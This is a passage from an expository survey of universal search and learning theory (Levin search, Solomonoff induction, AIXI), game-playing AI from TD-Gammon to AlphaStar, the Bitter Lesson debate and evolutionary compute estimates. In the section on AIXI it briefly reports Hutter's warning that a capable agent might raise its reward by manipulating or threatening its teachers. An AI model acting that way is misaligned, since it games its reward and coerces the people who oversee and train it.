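A machine doing 10<sup>15</sup> steps a second would find the 20-bit program in a thousandth of a second. The 100-bit program would take about 2.5 billion times the compute that trained Grok 4, if one step counts as one FLOP. No computer could find the 1,000-bit program this way. If each of the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe had done 10<sup>15</sup> steps a second since the Big Bang, they would have done only about 4 × 10<sup>112</sup> steps in total. The delays of 500 and 2,000 years therefore depend on growth that physics doesn't allow.

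A thousand bits is also very short for a program, only 125 characters of ordinary text. Turing thought a program for the imitation game might need 10<sup>9</sup> bits. The multiplier for a program of that length is a number with about 300 million digits.

Levin doubts that the constants have to be so large. He defines a solution's difficulty as the length of a program that produces it plus the base-2 logarithm of the program's running time, including the time to check the solution. His search reaches solutions of difficulty *k* in about 2<sup>*k*</sup> steps, so every bit that the programming language wastes doubles the time, and a good search needs an extremely compact language. Levin suspects, though he calls it only a feeling, that people have something like one built in. Their brains evolved for "jumping in trees", yet they prove Fermat's theorem, and they mostly agree about which ideas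 are neat and which are cumbersome. It is still an open question whether there is a search method that no other can beat tenfold, even on a selected infinite set of problems.

*The New AI* helps explain this suggestion. It describes Levin's search as starting from any assignment of probabilities to programs, and as taking the right program's running time divided by that program's probability. If the probability is one in a million, the search takes a million times as long as the program itself, even if the program is 1,000 bits long. Good initial probabilities could therefore make the search practical, but a person or evolution would have to supply them, so Levin's hope is compatible with McCarthy's view that the missing ingredient was ideas.

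Hutter found a way to avoid the large multiplier. His method spends 10% of its time searching through mathematical proofs for programs that provably solve the problem within a known time, 10% calculating those times, and 80% running the program with the shortest calculated time. On large enough problems, it takes about five times as long as the fastest such program, if the time limits are quick to calculate. Instead of the multiplier, it has a starting delay that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. By his formula, a 1,000-bit proof adds about 10<sup>309</sup> steps, times a constant he doesn't specify.

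### Solomonoff induction

Levin's search finds answers that a program can check at once. A learner often has to make predictions before it can check them. In the 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff worked out an ideal way to predict a sequence of binary digits. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the probability of a sequence that begins with *x* as

ξ(*x*) = Σ 2<sup>−ℓ(*p*)</sup>, summed over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

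Here ℓ(*p*) is the length of program *p* in bits. The formula gives the probability that a computer's output will begin with *x* if coin flips determine its program. Short programs count most because coin flips are more likely to produce them.

Suppose, for simplicity, that only two programs produce the sequence so far, 01010101. A 10-bit program prints 0 next, and a 15-bit program prints 1. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/32,768, a ratio of 32 to 1, so the method gives 0 a probability of 32/33, or about 97%.

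This method learns from remarkably little experience. If a program of *K* bits generates the sequence, and *p<sub>t</sub>* is the probability that the method gives to the correct digit at time *t*, then

Σ (1 − *p<sub>t</sub>*)<sup>2</sup> ≤ ½ × ln 2 × *K*

For a 1,000-bit program, the limit is about 347. Each time the method gives the correct digit a probability below one half, it adds more than a quarter to the sum, so this happens fewer than 1,400 times, no matter how long the sequence continues.

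No computer can carry out the method exactly, because the formula requires knowing every program that will ever print *x*. A program that has printed nothing for a century might print *x* on its next step or never. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether a program will stop, and the same difficulty arises here. A computer can approximate the sum by running more programs for longer, but it can't calculate how close the approximation is.

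### AIXI

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. Hutter extended the idea to an agent that acts, and called the result AIXI. In each cycle the agent takes an action *a* and receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. If it looks *m* cycles ahead, its action at time *t* is

arg max<sub>a(t)</sub> Σ<sub>o(t), r(t)</sub> … max<sub>a(t+m)</sub> Σ<sub>o(t+m), r(t+m)</sub> [*r*(t) + … + *r*(t+m)] × Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>

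The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that might be the agent's environment, and the last sum covers every *q* that would respond to the agent's actions with exactly the past and future observations and rewards being considered. As in Solomonoff's method, shorter programs weigh more. The formula multiplies this sum by the total future reward. The remaining sums average over what might happen after each action, and each "max" chooses the action with the highest average.

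For example, an agent has two buttons, and the left one always pays 1. Two programs fit its experience so far. In a 10-bit program the right button pays 0, and in a 12-bit program it pays 3. The shorter program gets four times the weight, so the agent gives the right button a one-in-five chance of paying 3. With one press left, it presses the left button, because the right one would pay only 0.6 on average. With three presses left, it tries the right button first. If that pays 3, the agent presses it twice more for a total of 9, and otherwise it collects 2 from the left button. This plan pays 3.4 on average, compared with 3 for pressing left every time. The formula leads the agent to explore when it has enough time to use what it finds.

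Hutter proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. This guarantee is weak, and he said only that he expected a stronger one. No agent can be sure of learning to do well everywhere. For example, if one of two doors leads to a room with no rewards and no exit, a new agent can't work out which door that is, even with unlimited computing power. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, reports that AIXI eventually learns to act optimally wherever a general agent can, but that in some settings nobody can guarantee that it will do so quickly.

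### A version that a computer could run

AIXI uses Solomonoff's sum, so no computer can run it either. Hutter therefore designed AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward it will bring. AIXI*tl* first goes through every possible proof up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate their expected reward. In each cycle, it runs these programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

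AIXI*tl* needs on the order of 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t* steps per cycle. With programs of up to 100 bits and a million steps, that is about 10<sup>36</sup> steps for every action, whereas Levin's search applies its multiplier once per problem. Checking proofs of up to 1,000 bits adds about 10<sup>307</sup> steps at the start. Even then, AIXI*tl* may miss a program that acts well but has no provable estimate to support its actions. It may also switch programs in the middle of a plan, which Hutter compares to taking over another player's game of chess.

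### The Monte Carlo approximation

Legg wrote in 2008 that practical methods based on these theories had all been "a mere shadow" of the originals. The most successful attempt came the next year in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009; final journal version 2011), which replaced both parts that make AIXI impossible to run.

For prediction, they replaced the set of all programs with a set of trees that predict the next binary digit from the most recent digits. The number of digits a tree uses can depend on what those digits are, and the tree counts how often a one or a zero has followed each pattern. If three ones and one zero have followed a pattern, the tree puts the probability of another one at (3 + ½) / (4 + 1), or 70%. The agent averages the predictions of all trees up to a depth *D*, again giving simpler trees more weight.

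Averaging them one at a time would take time proportional to 2 to the power of 2<sup>*D*</sup>, which is infeasible even when the depth *D* is small, and the agent used depths of up to 96. An existing algorithm called context tree weighting finds the same kind of average in time proportional to *D*, and no growth in computing power could have replaced it.

The agent planned by simulating a sample of possible futures instead of considering them all. It favoured actions that had done well in earlier simulations, but also returned to those it had rarely tried. On a workstation with eight processor cores, it came close to the best possible play on eight small tasks, though it started without the rules of any of them.

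| Task | Cycles of experience | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Maze of four squares in a row | 5,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| Maze with a piece of cheese | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Choosing between doors, with a tiger behind one | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| The same, but standing up first | 50,000 | 12.6 seconds |
| Grid of 16 squares | 25,000 | 0.3 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses, against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
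| Rock-paper-scissors, against a predictable opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 seconds |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

The same agent also played a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable. Its score rose with more experience and with more search, which supports the view that computing power can improve a general method.

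The results are still a long way from general intelligence. Half a million cycles is a lot of practice for noughts and crosses against an opponent who moves at random. Veness and colleagues also chose the tree depth and the number of steps to look ahead separately for each task. They wrote that the agent would do poorly wherever shallow trees predict badly, and that it would be unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound. Ideal exploration also took too much computation, so they had the agent take random actions during training.

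### From the theorems to a forecast

The theorems show that a general method can work with enough computing power, but not that growth in computing power alone will produce general intelligence. If some program of limited length and running time outperforms people, Hutter expects AIXI*tl* to do so as well, apart from a very large constant factor in time. The theorems don't establish whether running such a method would ever be practical. If computing power grows fourfold each year, the programs that Levin's search can find get only two bits longer each year. Later researchers have had programs search for learning algorithms, but these searches rely on better guidance than Levin's search has.

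The theorems also apply only once someone has specified the problem. Hutter points out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car, because good driving is difficult to define. Levin's search needs a quick way of checking answers. Hutter says it doesn't suit matrix multiplication, because checking a product by the methods he considers takes about as long as calculating it. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) notes the same requirement, and adds that where chance is involved, the same program can behave differently each time. This makes checking even harder. It takes roughly 10,000 games to tell a strategy that wins 51% of the time from one that wins half.

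AIXI needs a reward instead of a checkable answer. Hutter warned that a sufficiently intelligent agent might increase its reward by manipulating or threatening its teachers. More computing power would make such an agent better at getting the reward, which is useful only if the reward reflects what people want. So the theorems apply most directly to mapped processes and do not show how to map the rest of the world.

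### No free lunch

Another set of results, the no-free-lunch theorems, seems to rule out general learning. Suppose a learner has to sort eight objects into two classes and has seen the right answers for six. The other two can be classified in four ways. If all four are equally likely, any guess about either object is right half the time, whatever the learner has seen and however long it computes. In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved general versions of this result for learning and, with William Macready, for search. Averaged over all possible problems, every method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen.

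The usual reply is that the average covers mostly problems without any pattern, while the real world is highly regular. Patterns are rare among all possible sequences. There are 2<sup>1,000</sup> sequences of 1,000 binary digits, but fewer than 2<sup>980</sup> programs shorter than 980 bits, so fewer than one sequence in a million has a description that saves more than 20 bits. Photographs, speech and the motions of the planets have much shorter descriptions than random sequences of the same length. Solomonoff's method does better than chance on such data because it assigns higher probability to data with short descriptions, which doesn't contradict the theorems.

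The reply is convincing, but it only shows that general learning is possible, and a simple pattern can still take a lot of computation to find. In a common form of encryption, the public key is the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who knows the primes can read the messages. Hutter points out that the decryption rule is short, so AIXI would need to learn very little. But finding the primes takes an extremely long time, and AIXI*tl* would have to do it during its enormous starting delay.

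Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, argued that no efficient universal learner exists, even for a structured world. He hypothesized, but did not prove, that a learner must start with information about its environment that only a slow evolutionary search can discover. Raj measured efficiency by the experience a learner needs and ignored its computation. By that measure, Solomonoff's bound is evidence against his view, at least for prediction, because a predictor with unlimited computing power needs little experience even if it starts with no knowledge. Raj's view is more plausible for real computers, whose computing power is limited.

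Raj also estimated how much experience the slow search would take. He assumed that a learner with human abilities needs 400 million bits of starting information and that changing at most 30 bits can always produce an improvement. Trying all the combinations of 30 bits at each stage would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> years of learners' experience, or 170 million years with a billion learners at a time. Searching blindly for all 400 million bits at once would take incomparably longer, just as a lock is much harder to open if it doesn't click at each correct digit. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed 30 bits, since the search would take about 500 million times as much experience if the nearest improvement were 60 bits away.

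## Search and self-play in games, 1992 to 2019

Games were the first well-defined tasks on which researchers could test whether a general method keeps improving as it gets more computing power. Between 1992 and 2019, programs reached or passed the level of the best human players at backgammon, chess, Go and some video games. Computing power was important in every case, but was never the only factor.

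### TD-Gammon

Backgammon is poorly suited to deep search. Two dice can fall in 21 ways and each roll allows about 20 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions by about 400. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a program that learned to judge positions by playing against itself. It used a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights, to estimate how the game would end. After each roll, it scored every legal move and played the one with the highest score. When playing itself, it chose moves for both sides this way.

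The program learned from the difference between one estimate and the next. If *Y<sub>t</sub>* is the estimate after move *t*, then

change in weights = α × (*Y*<sub>t+1</sub> − *Y<sub>t</sub>*) × Σ λ<sup>t−k</sup> ∇*Y<sub>k</sub>*, summed over moves *k* = 1 to *t*

Here ∇*Y<sub>k</sub>* is the effect of a small change in each weight on the estimate after move *k*, and α is a small constant that sets how fast the network learns. If the estimated chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%, the formula raises the earlier estimates too. The constant λ determines how far back the correction reaches. At λ = 0.7, the estimate three moves earlier gets about a third of the full correction. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. Samuel's checkers program had learned from similar differences, but it could weigh only the features he supplied, while a neural network can form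 its own.

TD-Gammon's network started with random weights, and its first games of backgammon lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people. After 200,000 games, a network that had started with no knowledge of strategy played at a strong intermediate level, about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from experts' games and used hand-designed features. When Tesauro gave the new network the same features, it became much stronger than both. Version 2.1, which also searched a little way ahead, lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. According to the encyclopedia entry *TD-Gammon*, that version had trained on 1.5 million games. Tesauro expected larger networks and more practice to bring further gains, so his experiments leave open whether enough practice could have replaced the hand-designed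 features.

The program's play persuaded experts to abandon an opening move they had favoured for 30 years. But Tesauro thought that backgammon suited his method unusually well. The dice lead a program into varied positions even if it always plays the move it rates highest, and they help ensure that even random games end. Without dice, a program that plays itself might explore only a narrow range of positions and learn a terrible strategy that happens to work against its own play. Simple rules, such as not leaving a single piece exposed, are also enough to beat most beginners at backgammon. Tesauro guessed that such rules would be much less useful in chess and Go.

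### Deep Blue

In chess, success came first from search. IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997. It had 480 special chips and examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*). In three minutes it could examine every line of play to a depth of about 12 moves, counting each side's moves separately, and some forcing lines, such as series of checks, to about 40. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, put its sustained speed at the equivalent of 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> instructions a second. That is eight times the speed Moravec had thought in 1976 would match a human brain, though Deep Blue's chips could only play chess.

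Even this much power was useful only with an efficient way to search. Deep Blue relied on alpha-beta pruning, a method from the early decades of computer chess. Suppose a knight move would let the opponent capture a queen for nothing. That one reply is enough to reject the move, so the program needn't examine the other replies. If the program looks at the best moves first, pruning cuts the number of positions it must examine to roughly the square root of the full number. By Hsu's account, Deep Blue examined close to 40 billion positions for each move, and pruning made its search up to 40 billion times faster. At its best, pruning therefore gave a larger speedup than four decades of hardware progress, which made Deep Blue's hardware about 700 million times faster than the IBM 704 that ran Samuel's program.

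Deep Blue also contained a lot of human knowledge. An earlier version with 216 chips had lost to Kasparov 4 to 2 in 1996, after he found its weaknesses and won the last two games. Hsu concluded that speed alone had not been enough. For the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips but spent most of its time improving how the machine scored positions. The new chips recognized about 8,000 features, most of which people had designed and weighted by hand. Grandmasters chose the opening moves, and a database of 700,000 games influenced play when those prepared moves ran out.

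Campbell and colleagues did not credit Deep Blue's victory to any one factor. The rematch results can't separate the factors either, because the hardware and the chess knowledge both changed between the matches, and six games are too few. Adding chips also increased the machine's speed less than proportionally. The team estimated that the full machine used its processors at 8% to 12% efficiency, so its 480 chips did the work of roughly 40 to 60 fully efficient ones.

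### Go and learned evaluation

A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, and a Go player about 250. Even with ideal pruning, a search 12 moves deep would cover some 130,000 times as many positions in Go as in chess, a gap that would take 34 years to close if computing power doubled every two years. Evaluating positions was a bigger problem. A chess program can estimate much of a position's value by counting the pieces, but stones in Go are all alike and their value depends on the pattern around them. Nobody managed to write a good formula for that value. From 2006, programs avoided the problem by playing out each position to the end many times, with partly random moves, and counting the wins, which brought them to the level of strong amateurs.

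AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned to evaluate positions. DeepMind trained a network to predict experts' moves, using 30 million positions, and then improved it through self-play. A second network learned from self-play games to estimate who would win. AlphaGo combined both networks with a search, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by 4 games to 1. In an earlier match, AlphaGo had evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

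In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games and reached an Elo rating of 5,185. (On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.) When it played its network's top-rated move without searching, its rating was only 3,055, so the network alone didn't account for its strength.

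The design of the network mattered too. When DeepMind trained networks of different designs on the same games, each of two improvements added about 600 Elo points, enough to win about 97% of games against the unimproved version. Human effort had therefore moved from supplying knowledge of Go to designing the learner.

### The self-play loop of AlphaZero

DeepMind then removed the features that were specific to Go, such as the use of the board's symmetry, and applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described the result, AlphaZero, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its training repeats the following steps:

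1. A network, with random weights at first, takes a position and gives each move a probability. It also estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. Before each move, the program simulates 800 lines of play. It favours moves that the network considers probable, that have led to good positions in earlier simulations, or that it has seldom tried.
3. It chooses a move, with more chance of choosing those it simulated often. It does this for both sides until the game ends.
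4. The rules determine the result: −1, 0 or +1.
5. An update moves the network's estimates towards the actual result, and its probabilities towards the proportions in which the search tried each move.
6. The improved network plays the next games.

If the network gives a move a probability of 10% but the search uses 400 of its 800 simulations on that move, the update raises the probability towards 50%. If the network estimated the result at 0.2 and the program goes on to win, the update also raises that estimate towards 1.

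The loop works because a search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, which gives the network a better player to imitate. As the network improves, so does the search that uses it. The search also reduces the credit assignment problem by giving the network a target at every move, not just at the end of the game. Because the opponent is equally strong, the program seldom has long losing streaks.

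DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network.

| Game | Training time | Practice games | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days of training | 60 wins, 40 losses |

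Chess programmers objected that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish, which had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions and a fixed time of one minute per move. DeepMind later published the results of a longer match, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six.

AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, but it did far more arithmetic on each one, so it probably used more compute overall. Its algorithm was weak by the standard of how much practice it needed, and computing power made up for that weakness. AlphaZero played 44 million games in training, about 240 times as many as a person would play at ten games a day for 50 years.

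DeepMind used the same general method for every game but trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

### Learning the rules

AlphaZero still needed exact rules, because its search used them to work out the position after each move. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, learned to predict what it needed for planning. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three connected parts. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. The second takes that list and a possible action, and predicts the next list and any immediate reward. The third estimates which actions are good and how the game will end. The numbers needn't describe the board, as long as they lead to accurate predictions of rewards, results and good moves.

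MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also played 57 Atari video games, for which AlphaZero's method was unsuitable. Its median score across these games was about 20 times that of human testers, with both measured from the score for random play. It used 20 billion frames for each game, or more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second.

More search helped MuZero much less at Atari than at Go. In Go it kept improving with up to ten seconds of search per move, although it had searched for only about a tenth of a second per move in training. In Atari its performance levelled off at around 100 simulations, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected this was because its predictions were less accurate. If so, planning for longer can't correct errors in a program's model of its task.

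MuZero reduced the work of describing a task, since nobody had to supply rules for its search to use. Someone still had to supply a working game that provided the score and the legal moves in the actual position. MuZero could learn how a task worked, but only by practising on the real thing or a good simulation.

### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Two projects applied trial-and-error learning to video games in which players act continuously and see only part of the map. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between teams of five. It used a general learning method without search, and in ten months it played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the game. OpenAI estimated the compute at 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. In April 2019 the program beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none.

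The match used a restricted version of the game, with 17 of its more than 100 characters. OpenAI's engineers wrote fixed rules for some decisions, such as which items to buy. They also added rewards for intermediate achievements, such as collecting gold, to make it easier for the system to learn which actions helped it win in games that lasted tens of thousands of frames. After the match, OpenAI trained a new version from scratch, using the final design throughout. The new version needed about a fifth of the compute and won 98% of its games against the old one. Much of the compute for the old version had been used to train it with designs that the engineers later replaced.

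DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which some strategies beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. A program trained by ordinary self-play, learning only to beat its latest version, can go round this circle without getting better. DeepMind therefore trained a league of programs, some of which had the sole task of finding weaknesses in the others. It also started them from 971,000 recorded human games, and in tests without this data performance fell sharply. After 44 days of league training, with 32 TPUs for each program in training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players but still below the very best.

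### The exchange rate in Hex

The large projects seldom show how well a program would have played with more or less compute. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this with Hex, in which two players each try to connect their own sides of a diamond-shaped board. The board's size is easy to change without changing the rules. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 versions of them, and played these against one another. All the training took about 500 GPU-hours.

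Between random and perfect play, a tenfold increase in training compute raised the rating by about 500 Elo points on every size of board. A player with twice its opponent's compute therefore won about two thirds of the time. Jones noticed the same odds in a very simple game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. This suggests that training in Hex might amount to trying more strategies and keeping the best, though Jones said the match might be a coincidence.

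Each step up in board size required about seven times more compute for perfect play. If available compute grows fourfold a year, one step takes about 1.4 years. Training on a 9 × 9 board took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the trend continued to 19 × 19, the size of a Go board, the same card would need nearly 100,000 years. Progress was smooth and predictable, but the compute required rose exponentially with board size. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports similarly regular gains from compute in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago.

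Jones also measured how far training compute could replace inference compute, which a trained program uses while it plays. On the 9 × 9 board, a program trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much searching, for example ten positions per move instead of 150. This is worthwhile for a program that will play many games, since the extra training happens only once.

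Training and search can substitute for each other only within limits. A search must examine at least one position, and for any given network the gains from more search eventually level off. Jones had expected that improving play through search would take much less computing power than improving it through training. He suggested that the two are interchangeable because a search has to find a good move only for the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might arise.

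### The argument of *The Bitter Lesson*

Sutton published his essay in March 2019, a month before OpenAI Five beat OG. He argues that computing power grows little during a single research project, so researchers who want better results soon have to build in what they know about the subject. This works at first and is satisfying, but performance levels off, and the added knowledge makes the method harder to scale up. Meanwhile computing power keeps getting cheaper, until a general method based on search or learning does better.

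Sutton gave four cases. Deep Blue's search beat chess programs that imitated human understanding. Search and self-play did the same in Go about 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other hand-chosen features. Sutton concluded that the world is too complex for people to write down its contents, and that they should build into programs only methods for discovering them.

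Deep Blue's 8,000 features and its team's own account of the victory make the chess case weaker than it appears in the essay. The case is stronger with AlphaZero, which played better without any of those features. In Go, computing power was necessary, but so were Monte Carlo search and deep neural networks, which took researchers decades to develop. The four cases are also all successes. Friedberg's learning machine of 1958 was very general but failed, and a faster computer would not have changed that.

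Sutton wrote that massive computation helped in vision and speech once "a means was found to put it to good use". He therefore agreed with McCarthy that ideas were missing, but differed over which ideas to look for, recommending those that make use of more computation over those that describe a subject. That advice is useful for choosing a research project, but it can't show that a particular method will keep improving. Sutton did not claim that the methods of 2019 would reach general intelligence, or that any method would do so by a certain date, and he later doubted that language models were on the right path.

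### Brooks's reply

About a week later the roboticist Brooks argued in *A Better Lesson* that Sutton had overlooked most of the human work. The networks that succeeded at labelling images are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filter at every point of a picture. On a picture of 256 by 256 points, a three-by-three filter needs nine weights, while separate filters for every point would need about 590,000. Engineers chose this design because they knew an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn this for itself would increase the computation needed by many orders of magnitude.

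Brooks made the same point about data. A network trained for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a speed limit sign. People avoid this error because they know stop signs are red. Someone could collect and label enough pictures to teach it about colour, but that would be another way of building in knowledge. He also objected to the energy and money required. The computers in a self-driving car use about 2,500 watts and a human brain uses 20. Chips were improving more slowly, and training was becoming too expensive for universities.

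Later work partly answered the point about design. In 2020 researchers at Google introduced the Vision Transformer, a network with much less built-in knowledge of images than convolutional networks have. It did worse than they did after training on about a million pictures but better after 300 million, and it used less compute than the best of them. The network learned from data what engineers had previously supplied, without the huge increase in computing that Brooks expected. Its need for so many labelled pictures supports his objection about data.

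One reader of Brooks's essay answered its point about energy by arguing that people need about 10,000 hours to master a subject, while a machine may train for a few hours or days, so the total energy used might be similar. At 20 watts, 10,000 hours comes to 200 kilowatt-hours, which a 2,500-watt machine would use in 80 hours. Brooks replied that it takes 10,000 hours to become an expert, but that children learn many concepts in seconds. The reader also treated the power a car needs to run a trained network as the power needed to train one. If AlphaZero's 5,000 game-playing chips drew 40 watts each, they would use 200 kilowatt-hours in an hour.

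Brooks was right that computing power per chip could not keep growing at its old rate, but training compute kept rising because developers bought more chips. This made the cost problem worse for universities but did not stop the largest companies. Another reader thought Brooks and Sutton were both right, and expected the best systems to go on combining built-in knowledge with learning. He thought the difficulty was building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without also ruling out right ones. Convolution does this fairly well, but thirty years of expert advice on backgammon openings did not.

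### What games supply

Tesauro had already explained in 1995 why success at games might not carry over to other work. In a game, a program can simulate the whole environment exactly. It chooses from a list of legal moves and knows what each one does to the board, whereas a robot has to learn how a signal to its motors will move its arm. A game also provides unlimited experience. A program that learns to trade shares has a fixed amount of market history, and more computing power lets it study that history more times but doesn't add new data.

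Fast repetition matters because these methods need so many attempts. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. If a task could not be simulated and each attempt took ten minutes, making 44 million attempts one after another would take more than 800 years. More robots or more offices to practise in would shorten this, but more computers would not. Mistakes in a simulated game also harm no one, while a program that learned to treat patients by trial and error would harm many of them before it became competent.

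Games also have a result that nobody disputes. A chess program can detect checkmate without asking anyone. People may disagree about whether a teacher's lesson or a company's strategy succeeded, and they may have to wait years to find out. Someone who wants a program to practise such work has to choose a substitute that a computer can measure quickly. OpenAI chose one for Dota 2 when it rewarded its program for collecting gold, but its engineers could check that choice by counting wins.

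## The computation needed to repeat evolution, 2010 to 2023

Evolution is the strongest example for anyone who thinks that enough computation can make up for a weak algorithm. Living things reproduce with random changes, and the changes that lead to more offspring become more common. Nobody guided this process, and it didn't select directly for intelligence. It is an extremely wasteful way to search for good designs, yet with finite resources it produced human beings. In 1976, Moravec used evolution to argue that intelligence can't be extremely hard to produce. From 2010, several writers examined the argument more closely and tried to calculate how much computation it would take to repeat evolution.

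### The argument and its premises

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) gave a short version of the evolutionary argument. He reasoned that because evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, people can probably produce human-level AI "before long", by which he meant within centuries. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, but would have been surprised to see it within thirty years. He also thought that the main obstacle was software and that hardware trends were a poor guide to dates, so for him the argument had little to do with computing power.

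Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found two different arguments here. Both start from the same premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution, meaning that it doesn't take extraordinary luck.

One argument holds that if intelligence was not hard to evolve, engineers should not find it extremely difficult to build, and will therefore probably succeed before long. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that this inference needs separate evidence that engineers are good at solving such problems. Someone with enough confidence in engineers would not need the example of evolution.

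The other argument is the one that depends on computing power. It relies on genetic algorithms, which copy candidate designs with random changes and keep those that score best. Its third premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to do as much selection this way as natural selection did in our evolutionary past. If so, they could produce human-level intelligence without anyone understanding how it works.

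### Cotra's estimate of 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP

The best-known estimate of the compute required comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report she wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. (TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) A biological anchor is an estimate of the compute needed for machine intelligence, taken from the brain, a human lifetime or evolution. Cotra used six, and the largest was the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons. It has three inputs:

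- **Time.** Animals separated from other forms of life about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, which Cotra rounded to 10<sup>16</sup>.
- **Animals alive at once.** She used 10<sup>21</sup>, the middle of a range of 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> for nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms.
- **Computation per animal.** She assumed 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s for a nematode, since the well-studied species *C. elegans* has about 7,500 connections between its neurons.

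The total is

10<sup>16</sup> seconds × 10<sup>21</sup> animals × 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s = 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP

Cotra chose nematodes because small animals are so numerous. Today's seven billion people, at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each, do about as much computation as all the nematodes. But people did not exist for most of evolutionary history, when nematodes were probably as numerous as they are now.

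The result is about 200 trillion times the compute used to train Grok 4. Compute would take 24 years to grow that much if it quadrupled every year, and 95 years if it doubled every two years.

The formula multiplies its inputs, so a tenfold error in any one of them changes the total tenfold. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 10<sup>41</sup> |
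| 600 million years, without rounding | 1.9 × 10<sup>41</sup> |
| A full billion years | 3.2 × 10<sup>41</sup> |
| 10<sup>20</sup> nematodes | 10<sup>40</sup> |
| 10<sup>22</sup> nematodes | 10<sup>42</sup> |
| 10 FLOP/s for each connection between neurons | 7.5 × 10<sup>41</sup> |
| 1,000 FLOP/s for each of a nematode's 302 neurons | 3 × 10<sup>42</sup> |
| 1.2 million FLOP/s for each neuron | 4 × 10<sup>45</sup> |

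The length of time hardly affects the total. The number of nematodes could change it by a factor of ten either way, and the computation per animal could change it much more. Cotra's 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s allows slightly more than one operation a second for each connection, which is close to what she assumed for the human brain. The last two rows use Shulman and Bostrom's figures for simulating a neuron, first with a very simple model and then with a realistic model of its electrical behaviour. Nobody knows how much of that detail would be needed to repeat evolution.

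### Estimates from neurons and from sunlight

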